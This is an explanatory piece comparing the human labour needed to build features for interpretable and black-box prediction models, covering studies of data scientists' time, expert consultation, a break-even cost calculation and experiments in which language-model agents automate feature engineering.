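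On average, a task took 12.3 hours and 878 new lines of code. Exploring and coming up with ideas took at most 5 of those hours, so more than 7 went into computing the features and preparing them for the model.

The neural network took about half an hour of human work and 56 lines of code per task. It treats each row as a point connected to related rows in other tables, and it updates a description of each row using the connected rows. Training adjusts how the network combines this information. A customer's final description therefore reflects their purchases and the products they bought, without anyone deciding which totals or averages to calculate. The only new code for each task defines the outcome to predict.

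The network matched or beat the data scientist on 11 of the 15 tasks. It was stronger on yes-or-no outcomes than on quantities such as sales. To predict quantities, Robinson and colleagues had to pass the network's learned features to boosted trees, and the data scientist still did better in several cases.

The recorded hours cover only the extra work for each new task and exclude time spent on code shared across tasks, including the network itself. The network saved about 177 hours over all 15 tasks, which would justify a lot of setup. A hospital that needs a single model would save about 12 hours, and its staff could easily spend longer than that learning to run the network.

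The study had only one participant, so it can't show how much data scientists differ, and its procedure didn't include consulting a domain expert. At most three of the tasks were medical, and these concerned clinical trials rather than the treatment of individual patients. Others concerned book reviews, fashion sales and Formula 1 races. The network did badly on the clinical-trial data with its standard settings, so Robinson and colleagues changed them. Even then, boosted trees using only the columns that already described each trial were about as good at predicting whether a trial would meet its main goal (an AUC of 0.70, against 0.69 for the network).

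The data scientist's features went into boosted trees, which are black boxes. A chart of the most important features for the clothing task lists 30, far more than a scoring system could include. The 12.3 hours therefore cover only the work of creating features. A readable model would need further work to choose a few of those features, fit a restricted model and have an expert review it.

The fixed steps also left out the usual feedback loop, as Hayler and colleagues point out, so the 12.3 hours are closer to the time needed for a first round than for a finished model.

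In one task, predicting the success of clinical trials, the data scientist did go back and correct the features. The first ones had leaked information from the validation data (the held-out cases used for tuning) into the training data. The model scored extremely well in validation, then did worse on the test data than boosted trees without any engineered features. This was a second round of feature engineering, but comparing two scores was enough to reveal the mistake, without anyone reading the model.

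### Software that builds the features

Much of the data scientist's time went into summarising linked tables, which software can also do. Hayler and colleagues tested a method that uses Deep Feature Synthesis, the algorithm that beat most human teams in three competitions, to flatten each database into a single table. A tabular foundation model then makes the predictions. On 21 tasks, this combination ranked above every other method tuned under the same rules, including the kind of network that had matched the data scientist. Only a pretrained network with its own tuning procedure ranked higher.

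Following the links between tables for two steps worked about as well as following them further. This is encouraging for readable models, because a total or an average over two links is still fairly easy to explain. Hayler and colleagues included a baseline that uses no features and predicts the best constant for each customer or product from its past outcomes. Even this baseline beat each of two specialised networks on 4 of the 21 tasks.

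These results suggest that a hospital could get many useful features without paying someone for 12 hours of work per task. Hayler and colleagues gave the flattened tables only to foundation models, so the results don't show whether a readable model could use those features well. Computing time replaces some of the saved labour. Preparing a database often takes hours, and one of the specialised networks needed more than 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor for a single task. Boosted trees on the raw columns finished the same task in under 30 seconds.

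Most published tools for automatic feature engineering are hard to use. In *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?*, Schäfer, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 53 methods. They found no code for 26 and tried to install and run the other 27. Their detailed list shows that 11 worked and 16 did not, although they write in the text that 16 worked. Ten of the 27 had proper documentation, seven had an active community of developers, and none let the user limit both computing time and memory. Seven always used the test cases when building features, which a hospital cannot do for patients who have not yet arrived.

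Schäfer and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend any of the methods to practitioners, but their standard is strict. Featuretools, the program that Hayler and colleagues built on, is among the 16 failures even though it has good documentation and active developers. One likely reason is that the test used single tables, while Featuretools is meant for linked ones. An analyst with the right kind of data may find it useful, but choosing a tool and getting it to run takes skill.

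### How data scientists divide their time

Data scientists often say that preparing data takes 80% of their time. The blog post *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data?* (2020) traces the figure through citations from an IBM marketing page, to a Harvard Business Review article, to another IBM page, and finally to a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a data-labelling company. The survey gave 60% for cleaning and organising data, and adding the 19% for collecting it brings the total to about 80%. CrowdFlower asked what data scientists spend the *most* time doing, so the percentages may be shares of people who named each activity, not shares of their working hours.

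The saying is older than the survey. In 2014 the New York Times gave a range of 50% to 80%, based on interviews and expert estimates. McMaster University's *Defining tidy (and therefore usable) data* credits the figure to a book on data cleaning by Dasu and Johnson. Bruno (2020), in *Cost of Data Wrangling*, notes that a European Union report uses "up to 80%" as a rule of thumb without making clear where it came from. Sheni and colleagues write that devising and computing features could take up to 90% of the available time, but they give no source.

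Surveys that asked about shares of time reported lower figures. In Kaggle's 2018 survey, gathering data took about 11% of a typical project and cleaning it took 15%. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds* reports that in a 2020 survey by Anaconda, a company that distributes data science software, loading and cleaning data took about 45% of data scientists' time. VentureBeat's *What are data scientists' biggest concerns?* gives Anaconda's 2022 figure as 38%, compared with 9% for selecting models. In *2025 State of Data Analysts in the Age of AI*, Alteryx reports that 1,400 analysts spent an average of 10 to 11 hours a week collecting and preparing data, or about a quarter of a 40-hour week. Alteryx sells software for this work, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

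The surveys covered different jobs and used different wording, so the falling percentages do not prove that the work has become quicker. The percentages also combine feature engineering with chores such as fixing date formats, which a black box usually needs too. The 2022 figures are consistent with Rudin's description of real projects, in which people spend much more time on the data than on choosing an algorithm, but they do not measure how much extra time a readable model takes.

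The blog post also questions whether this time is wasted, arguing that data scientists come to understand their data by cleaning and exploring it, as the New York power-grid team did with cable records and trouble tickets. If so, software that does this work for them could also remove some chances to notice a fault.

### Working with domain experts

The surveys leave out the experts' time. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people, most of them data scientists, who build or manage prediction models at 20 companies. The interviewees' accounts show how often analysts need to consult other people.

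The consultation can start before anyone builds a model. One data scientist in finance would ask clients what they thought drove the outcome, then go through the available variables with them. In banks and other regulated businesses, some data scientists and auditors together write a document that explains each feature, how the team computed it, and why using it should not break the law.

The work continues after the first model. A physician who works on hospital models said the team held feedback meetings about every three weeks and repeated them "over, and over, and over again". Ten rounds at that pace would take about seven months, even if each involved only a few hours of work. Another interviewee needed several discussions to learn which features doctors could act on. The doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features and wanted to see the five things they always check.

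In the meetings, experts noticed features that the team had coded wrongly and others that had far too much influence on the predictions. But experts can be mistaken too. One consultant used "superstition" to describe clients' beliefs about their business that the data did not support. He said most of what clients expected was true, so the analyst had to spend time finding out which beliefs were false.

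Some teams could not get as much of the experts' time as they wanted. Schedules did not always match, and at least one interviewee regretted not having more discussions with the people who would use the model. No interviewee mentioned having a tool, bought or homemade, for collecting experts' comments between meetings. Hong and colleagues suggest building one.

Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals and did not measure hours. They heard mainly from data scientists, who may see the value of meetings more readily than doctors who have to leave a ward to attend. Many of the interviewees worked with black-box models, so much of this consultation is needed to build any model that other people must trust.

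### Costs that a black box also has

A black-box model needs checking and explaining after it is built. When a bank turns down a loan application, its staff want to know why and what the applicant could change. Several of Hong and colleagues' interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP, two tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. One found that LIME gave very different results each time he ran it. In a scoring system, the points on the card are the exact contributions.

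In Anaconda's *State of Data Science & AI Report* (2025), a survey of 211 practitioners, 48.6% said they were very confident in explaining their models' decisions to regulators, executives or customers. The report does not separate readable models from black boxes, so it cannot show how much a readable model would help. But an organisation that has to give such explanations should count the hours spent explaining a black box as part of the work of using one.

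Both kinds of model also need upkeep when the data change, for example when doctors begin to order a test for different patients. In Anaconda's survey, 16% of respondents named loss of accuracy over time as a challenge in putting models into use. Some of Hong and colleagues' interviewees said a fault may be in the software around the model, and a data engineer at a bank could wait several days for the results of a check on past data. An analyst can inspect a readable model quickly, but the inspection won't reveal a broken data feed.

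Rudin describes a shortage of people trained to build interpretable models, but people who can build black boxes are also scarce. In Anaconda's survey, 23% of respondents named deep learning engineering as one of their most critical skills gaps, so some organisations would struggle to build a good neural network. They can buy a finished black box, but then they depend on the seller to maintain it.

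Searching for a short model is harder and takes more computing time, but the added expense is usually small. RiskSLIM needed nearly four hours on one artificial dataset, and even that costs much less than four hours of a doctor's time.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show what would have to be true for Rudin's judgement that the effort is worth its cost when the stakes are high:

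yearly cost = (rounds × cost of a round) / years of use + yearly upkeep

yearly benefit = decisions a year × errors avoided per decision × cost of an error

The number of errors avoided is the number of harmful mistakes that only the black box would make, minus the number that only the readable model would make.

The numbers in this example are invented, though the analyst's hours are close to the average that Robinson and colleagues recorded. Suppose each round takes an analyst 12 hours at $60 an hour and a doctor 4 hours at $150 an hour. A round then costs $720 + $600 = $1,320, and ten rounds cost $13,200. If the hospital uses the model for five years and spends two more rounds a year on upkeep, the yearly cost is $2,640 for the first ten rounds plus $2,640 for upkeep, or $5,280. The table shows how many errors the model would have to avoid to cover that cost in four settings.

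| Setting | Decisions a year | Cost of an error | Errors to avoid each year | As a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | 20,000 | $50,000 | 0.11 | 1 in 189,000 |
| Small clinic | 500 | $50,000 | 0.11 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Lender making small loans | 20,000 | $500 | 11 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Shop sending out vouchers | 20,000 | $2 | 2,640 | 1 in 8 |

The large hospital recovers the labour cost if the readable model avoids one error in about nine years. Even if the labour cost ten times as much, the model would need to avoid only about one error a year. To break even, the shop would have to avoid an error in one of every eight decisions, which is hardly plausible. On these numbers, Rudin is right that labour is cheap when errors are very costly, but her restriction to high-stakes decisions matters because the shop would probably lose money.

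But the calculation assumes that the readable model avoids errors, which the studies of accuracy do not establish. If it instead made one more harmful error per 1,000 patients than the black box, the large hospital would have 20 extra errors a year, at a cost of $1 million, compared with $5,280 for labour. The high stakes that can justify the labour also make a small loss of accuracy very expensive. The calculation therefore supports paying for the rounds to find out how good a readable model can be, but not using that model regardless of the result.

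If the two models make equally costly errors, the feature work prevents no harm and leaves the hospital $5,280 a year worse off. The hospital could still break even if the work saved 88 hours a year that analysts would otherwise spend checking and explaining the black box. Saving that much time seems possible in a bank that must justify thousands of refusals, but less likely where nobody asks for reasons.

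The comparison also changes if the black box gets the same ten rounds of feature work, since it can use the corrected data too. The only remaining benefit of readability is that people can find faults they would miss without reading the model, such as the low risk it predicts for pneumonia patients with asthma. The readable model also takes less extra work in this comparison, because the hospital does the feature work either way.

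Delay could cost far more than labour. With a meeting every three weeks, ten rounds take 30 weeks. Suppose any reasonably good model would prevent ten errors a year compared with having no model, and each error costs $50,000. Waiting 30 weeks would allow almost six of those errors, at a cost of nearly $290,000, or about 22 times the cost of the ten rounds. The hospital could avoid most of this loss by using an early version in the meantime, but that version might contain faults that would come to light in later rounds.

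The organisation that builds a model pays for the feature work, but other people bear much of the harm from the model's errors. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant loses some interest, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house. If the lender counts only its own losses, it will do less feature work than the total harm from its errors would justify. This gives regulators a reason to require the work, as Rudin's proposals would, instead of leaving the decision to each company.

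Money is also a poor measure when skilled people are scarce. Ten rounds for each of twenty outcomes would take 2,400 hours of an analyst's time, which is more than one person works in a year, and 800 hours of doctors' time. The network of Robinson and colleagues, at half an hour per outcome, would need about 10 hours in total once it was set up. The hospital might be willing to pay for a second analyst but unable to find one, and the doctors' 800 hours would come out of patient care. With one analyst, the hospital would do better to use repeated rounds only for the few predictions where a mistake does the most harm.

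## Experiments in which language models do the feature work

A hospital with only one analyst might use a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, for part of the feature work. Deep Feature Synthesis combines columns without knowing what they mean, but a language model can use column names and descriptions, and what it learned from medical or business writing, to propose features that suit the problem. It can also write the code that computes them. Writing this code took most of the data scientist's time in the RELBENCH study.

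### The basic loop

*Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) introduced CAAFE, an early system of this kind that later researchers use as a baseline. CAAFE gives the language model a description of the dataset, the name and type of each column, the share of missing values and ten sample rows. The language model replies with code for a new feature and a comment on why it should be useful. The software then fits a prediction model with and without the feature, and keeps the feature if accuracy and AUC on validation data rise on average. The language model receives the result and proposes another feature, for ten rounds. If the code fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again.

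This loop resembles a round of iterative feature engineering, but it doesn't include a conversation with an expert. Nobody inspects the fitted model either, since only its scores go back to the language model.

With GPT-4 as the language model, CAAFE raised the mean AUC on 14 small datasets from 0.798 to 0.822. About three quarters of that gain came from one dataset, tic-tac-toe, where the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.95. The task there is to tell from a finished board whether the first player has won, and a feature that counts completed lines almost determines the answer. On the other 13 datasets the average gain was 0.006, and for credit risk, diabetes and kidney stones it was 0.002 or less.

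The prediction model, TabPFN (a forerunner of TabPFN-3), could solve tic-tac-toe perfectly without new features, so Hollmann and colleagues reduced the training data to leave room for improvement. The large gain therefore fits the theoretical expectation that computed features help most when there are few cases.

The training data of language models may also include public datasets and other people's solutions to them. Four of the datasets tested were newer than almost all of GPT-4's training data, and the average gain on these was 0.004.

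Küken and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data*, tested four then-current language models and found that they were biased toward simple features. The models usually kept choosing the same few features. This wastes rounds if the prediction model is a black box that can work out simple combinations by itself. In a scoring system, a feature's simplicity is an advantage if the feature is also useful.

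Newer language models do better at feature engineering. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*, Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026) ran CAAFE on 13 datasets with XGBoost as the prediction model. The average AUC was 0.852 with GPT-3.5 and 0.871 with GPT-5.

### What the repeated rounds add

Huang, Tichelman and colleagues (2026), in *RelAgent*, built an agent, a language model that can run tools and use the results to choose its next step. The agent explores a database of linked tables, writes queries that compute features, and picks one of seven types of tree-based model. Software fits the model and returns its score, warnings, and some of its best and worst predictions. The agent can also look through a record of all its earlier attempts, for example to find the cases that a new feature corrected. Each search for features and a model lasts up to 60 turns. Huang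 and colleagues ran five searches per task and kept the model with the best validation score.

They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives average AUCs on 12 yes-or-no tasks from the RELBENCH benchmark.

| Version of the system | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.784 |
| No access to the record of earlier attempts | 0.758 |
| Codes in place of the names of tables and columns | 0.744 |
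| No testing before the final answer | 0.669 |

Testing made the biggest difference, but its effect varied widely by task. Without it, the AUC fell by about 0.01 or less on three tasks and by more than 0.24 on two. On one task it fell to 0.50, the same as guessing, which suggests that the features or settings were broken rather than merely unrefined. Testing therefore helps partly by allowing fixes to mistakes that a programmer would also catch on a first run.

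The record of earlier attempts is closer to what Rudin has in mind, because it lets the agent study a model's errors in detail. Including this record raised the average AUC by 0.026, but about 60% of the gain came from two small tasks about Formula 1 races, where the results of separate searches varied by several hundredths. Replacing meaningful names with codes lowered the average AUC by 0.039, a rough indication of how much the agent relied on knowledge of the subject.

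Huang and colleagues describe one search turn by turn. The task was to predict whether a user of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would be active in the next three months. The first model had a validation AUC of 0.717. The agent looked at the model and found that the features for different types of vote were constant or contributed little. It replaced them with counts of the different posts each user had recently voted on, and the AUC rose to 0.782.

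The score rose much more, from 0.788 to 0.899, when the agent kept its features and switched from LightGBM to a version of XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. Poor settings probably explain the low scores earlier in the search, because in a separate experiment that allowed only LightGBM, the agent reached a test AUC of 0.902 on the same task. The jump therefore probably doesn't contradict Rudin's view that the choice of algorithm matters little once the features are good.

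Later turns added little. The average test AUC was 0.778 with a limit of 10 turns, 0.789 with 30 and 0.784 with 60. In *LeJOT-AutoML*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that predicts how long data-processing jobs will take on rented computers. Over three rounds, R² rose from 0.61 to 0.80 and then to 0.81.

More searching also does not guarantee that an agent finds the right feature. In an artificial test, Huang and colleagues asked the agent to work out a rule about triangles in a network, and made the rule harder to spot by linking every point to itself. The agent found the exact rule in one of three searches. In the other two, it never excluded the self-links, despite a budget of 30 attempts.

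Some systems repeat the feature work without refining it. In *FeatEHR-LLM*, Karami, Atienza and colleagues (2026) had a language model write features for intensive care records. To protect privacy, the model receives only the name, unit and summary statistics of each measurement, such as heart rate, not patients' records. It writes five functions per measurement, each with a clinical rationale. It also proposes 20 clinical questions that involve several measurements and writes code to answer them.

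Five rounds of feature generation gave an average AUC 0.018 higher than one round. In each later round, Karami and colleagues' procedure adds more features from the language model to the existing ones, without using the earlier models' accuracy. The gain therefore shows the benefit of having more features rather than of learning from a model's errors.

### Speed and accuracy compared with human work

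The comparison most relevant to hospitals comes from *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025). The Stanford team wanted to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years of treatment, and spent more than a year building features by hand before automating the process. Doctors and data scientists held biweekly meetings, read physicians' notes together and discussed which facts mattered. They decided, for instance, that tumour volume was informative and that the share of each biopsy sample containing cancer could represent it.

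The team then had to find these values in the records of 147 patients. Simple search rules failed for most features. Reports used different names for the regions of the prostate and switched between centimetres and millimetres. Some gave the length of the cancer in one section and the length of the whole sample in another, so a reader had to find both and divide. The doctors needed help from pathologists to interpret the wording.

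The automated system, SNOW, divides this work among several agents. One reads the notes and proposes features, and another extracts the values for each patient. A validation agent compares a sample of these values with the notes. It can accept a feature, drop it, have its values cleaned up, or send it back with better instructions for extraction. The loop continues until the agent has accepted or dropped every feature. The agent checks whether each feature reflects the notes correctly, which automates the expert's reading of the records. The loop does not automate the inspection of a model, because the agent never tests whether a feature improves the prediction.

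In a revised version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.767 with SNOW's features and 0.762 with the clinicians' features. In the first version, the clinicians' features did slightly better, at 0.771 against 0.761. Each set of features went into a logistic regression together with basic facts such as age. Those basic facts alone gave an AUC of 0.691 in the first version.

This tie proves very little, because the cancer returned in only 11 of the 147 patients, according to the paper's first version. With so few recurrences, an AUC of 0.767 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to above 0.9. Testing both sets of features on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but either set could still be better by 0.1. The paper's own margins are much narrower, at 0.041 for SNOW and 0.026 for the clinicians. In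 the first version, such margins measure how much the AUC varied when the researchers split the same patients in different ways, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few recurrences.

Wang and colleagues also ran SNOW on 2,084 heart failure patients from an outside database, without adapting it to the new task. The AUC was 0.851 for death within 30 days and 0.763 for death within a year. SNOW's features did better than basic facts alone and better than methods that turn notes into long lists of numbers with no clear meaning. This larger test is good evidence that SNOW can find useful information in notes. It doesn't show that SNOW matches doctors, because building features by hand for so many patients was impractical, so the test had no doctor-built features for comparison.

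The saving in time is more convincing than the tie in accuracy. SNOW needed 12 hours of running time and 5 hours of clinicians' oversight for the prostate cancer patients. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was about one forty-eighth of the expert effort the manual process took, which implies roughly 240 hours of manual work, or more than an hour and a half per patient. But the 12 and 5 hours exclude the time needed to set up the system, and the team designed the agents by copying the steps it had developed by hand. The year of meetings was therefore part of the work of building the first automated system, although other hospitals may not have to repeat it.

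Ma and colleagues timed a task where mistakes cost money rather than lives. Their company, Lenovo, wants to choose the cheapest computers that will finish a job on time, so it needs to predict how long the job will take on each type. Manual feature engineering takes about a month and produced some 40 features, while the agents produced more than 200 in 20 to 30 minutes. Both sets went into prediction models, with these results:

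| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average error as a percentage | 19.5% | 20.1% |
| Average error in absolute terms | 79 | 123 |
| Saving on computing costs | 27.9% | 19.0% |

The percentage errors are almost equal, but the automated model's absolute error is 56% larger, which suggests that it makes its worst mistakes on long jobs. A more serious fault appears in one example, where the manual model predicted that a job would take 206 seconds on the weakest computer and 52 on the most powerful, while the automated model predicted 167 and 147. The predictions are meant to help the company choose a machine, but the automated model's would give it little reason to pay for a faster one.

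Ma and colleagues attribute this weakness to missing information. The engineers had used the history of changes to the computers and their prices, but the agents' tools gave no comparable access to it. The language model might have built similar features with access to those records.

RelAgent did better when compared with a data scientist. Its AUC averaged 0.784 across the 12 RELBENCH tasks, compared with 0.756 for boosted trees using the data scientist's features, and was higher on 11 of them. The exception was the only medical task, predicting whether a clinical trial would meet its main goal, where RelAgent scored 0.719 and the data scientist's features scored 0.720. *ReFuGe* (2026), which also uses agents to refine database features over several rounds, scored 0.722 on that task.

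An average search took 35 minutes and cost about $1.57 in language model fees, so five searches took about three hours of computing and cost about $8. The data scientist had needed 12 hours per task for little more than a first round. RelAgent could also choose its prediction model, whereas the data scientist's features had gone into LightGBM. When Huang and colleagues restricted RelAgent to LightGBM too, its lead shrank from 0.028 to 0.003. When they used a newer version of TabPFN on both sets of features, its lead was 0.032. The advantage of the agent's features therefore depends on the model that uses them.

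### People choosing between suggestions

Instead of replacing the expert, a system can ask for help when it is most uncertain. In the method that Li and colleagues developed, a language model proposes 15 features per round, and a separate statistical model estimates how much each would improve the score. Each estimate comes with a margin of error. The system provisionally picks feature A, the one with the highest estimate plus margin, and takes the next highest as feature B. It asks a person to choose between them only if both of these conditions hold:

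estimate for B + margin for B > estimate for A − margin for A

margin for A + margin for B ≥ cost of asking

Suppose the estimated gain is 2 ± 1 for A and 1.5 ± 1 for B, and the penalty for asking is 1.5. B's gain could be as high as 2.5 and A's as low as 1, so the first condition holds. The margins add up to 2, which is more than the penalty, so the system asks the person. If the estimate for B were 0.5 ± 0.3, B's gain would be at most 0.8, which is below A's minimum of 1, so the system would not ask.

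Li and colleagues tested this with 31 machine learning engineers, researchers and graduate students, who built features to predict airline passengers' satisfaction. Some participants directed the language model with written instructions. Others answered questions whenever the language model generated them, and the rest received questions only when the two conditions held. The last group finished fastest and reported the lowest mental load. Its final models were also significantly better than those of the group that gave written instructions.

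The participants knew about machine learning rather than airlines, so the researchers gave them a list of the most important features. The study had no comparison group without human input, so it cannot show how much the participants' choices added. The researchers did compare results with and without expert input on 13 datasets, but GPT-4o stood in for the human expert. Its choices raised the average AUC by only 0.002 to 0.003. The researchers split these datasets only into training and validation sets, so the reported scores seem to come from the same cases that guided up to 50 rounds of feature selection.

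The result is still useful for planning, because experts can answer a few well-chosen questions faster than they can direct the whole process, which matters when a doctor has little time. But asking a doctor only which of two features will raise a score uses little of what the doctor knows. The doctor has no chance to say that 0 means "not measured" or that both features are misleading.

### Whether black boxes gain just as much

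Most of these systems feed their features into black-box models. Huang and colleagues call RelAgent's predictions "intrinsically interpretable" because each feature is a query that people can read. A typical final model uses seven queries, and an expert could check them all. But one query can produce several features, and the model for Stack Exchange had 45 features. The model then combines its features through as many as 500 decision trees, which is too many for a person to follow.

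Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent wrote its own rules for combining the features, instead of having an algorithm fit a model. Its average AUC was only 0.699. This is a poor test of readable models, because an algorithm such as RiskSLIM would have used the data to choose the points in a scoring system. A scoring system or an additive model fitted to the same features might have come much closer to 0.784.

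The automated features make black-box models more accurate. With the newer version of TabPFN as the prediction model, the average AUC on the RELBENCH tasks was 0.749 with the data scientist's features, 0.756 with Deep Feature Synthesis and 0.781 with RelAgent's features. On eight intensive care tasks, the features that Karami and colleagues generated raised the AUC of boosted trees by an average of 0.030 over simple summaries such as the mean and maximum. They also beat the features from tsfresh, a program that computes standard statistics for any series of measurements, on seven of the eight tasks, but the average lead over all eight was 0.009, no larger than the margin of error on a single score. Most of the improvement over simple summaries may therefore come from summarising the measurements in more detail rather than from medical knowledge.

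These features would narrow the gap between readable models and black boxes only if the readable models gained more from them. The SNOW study used a readable type of model but did not test a black box on the same features. Hollmann and colleagues did pass CAAFE's features to a logistic regression, but they had selected those features using TabPFN. A fair test would run the whole loop twice, selecting features once with a readable model and once with a black box.

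Reducing the labour of feature work weakens the objection that readable models take too much of it. It also makes black-box models easier to improve, so it is not by itself a reason for an organisation to prefer either kind of model.

### What is left for experts

In all these experiments, people chose the outcome before the language model started. For prostate cancer, this required medical judgement. Wang and colleagues defined recurrence by blood levels of the protein PSA, with different rules for patients treated with surgery and with radiation. They excluded 21 patients who had radiation within five years of surgery, because nobody could know whether the cancer would have returned without the radiation. An agent that receives a finished outcome column cannot question such decisions.

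Software can catch some leakage. Ma and colleagues built a checker that rejects any feature that would not be available before a job starts. The checker used about a third of the system's running time, and they do not report how many leaks it missed. RelAgent instructs the language model to use only records from before the prediction date, and the software rejects queries that do not match the cases correctly. But a date in a database may not be the date when staff knew the fact, as with billing codes that a hospital finalises after the patient has left. Someone who knows how the hospital works has to point this out.

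A readable feature can also be wrong. Karami and colleagues told the language model that every function must return a number, with a default such as 0 or "false" if a patient has no measurements. A function that detects episodes of low blood pressure would then give the same answer for a patient with normal readings as for one with no readings. The same kind of fault made pneumonia patients without a recorded heart rate look safe. Karami and colleagues warn that understandable code is not necessarily clinically valid and recommend that clinicians review the features before use.

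An expert's review of the features could take longer than the rest of the work. For a database with 95 measurements, the procedure can generate up to 2,875 functions, and a doctor who spent one minute on each would need about 48 hours. Systems that produce fewer features take less of the expert's time, even if the language model costs the same to run.

Huang and colleagues warn that an automated search may find features that reveal sensitive facts about people, and call for privacy controls and fairness checks in areas such as healthcare and finance. For example, a postcode might improve a lender's predictions but also act as a proxy for race. The lender cannot tell from a validation score whether using the postcode is legal or moral, and remains responsible for the decision.

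These remaining tasks limit how much money automation can save. In the earlier break-even example, an agent that did all of the analyst's work for $8 would cut the cost of a round from $1,320 to $608, but the hospital would still need the same number of hours from the doctor.
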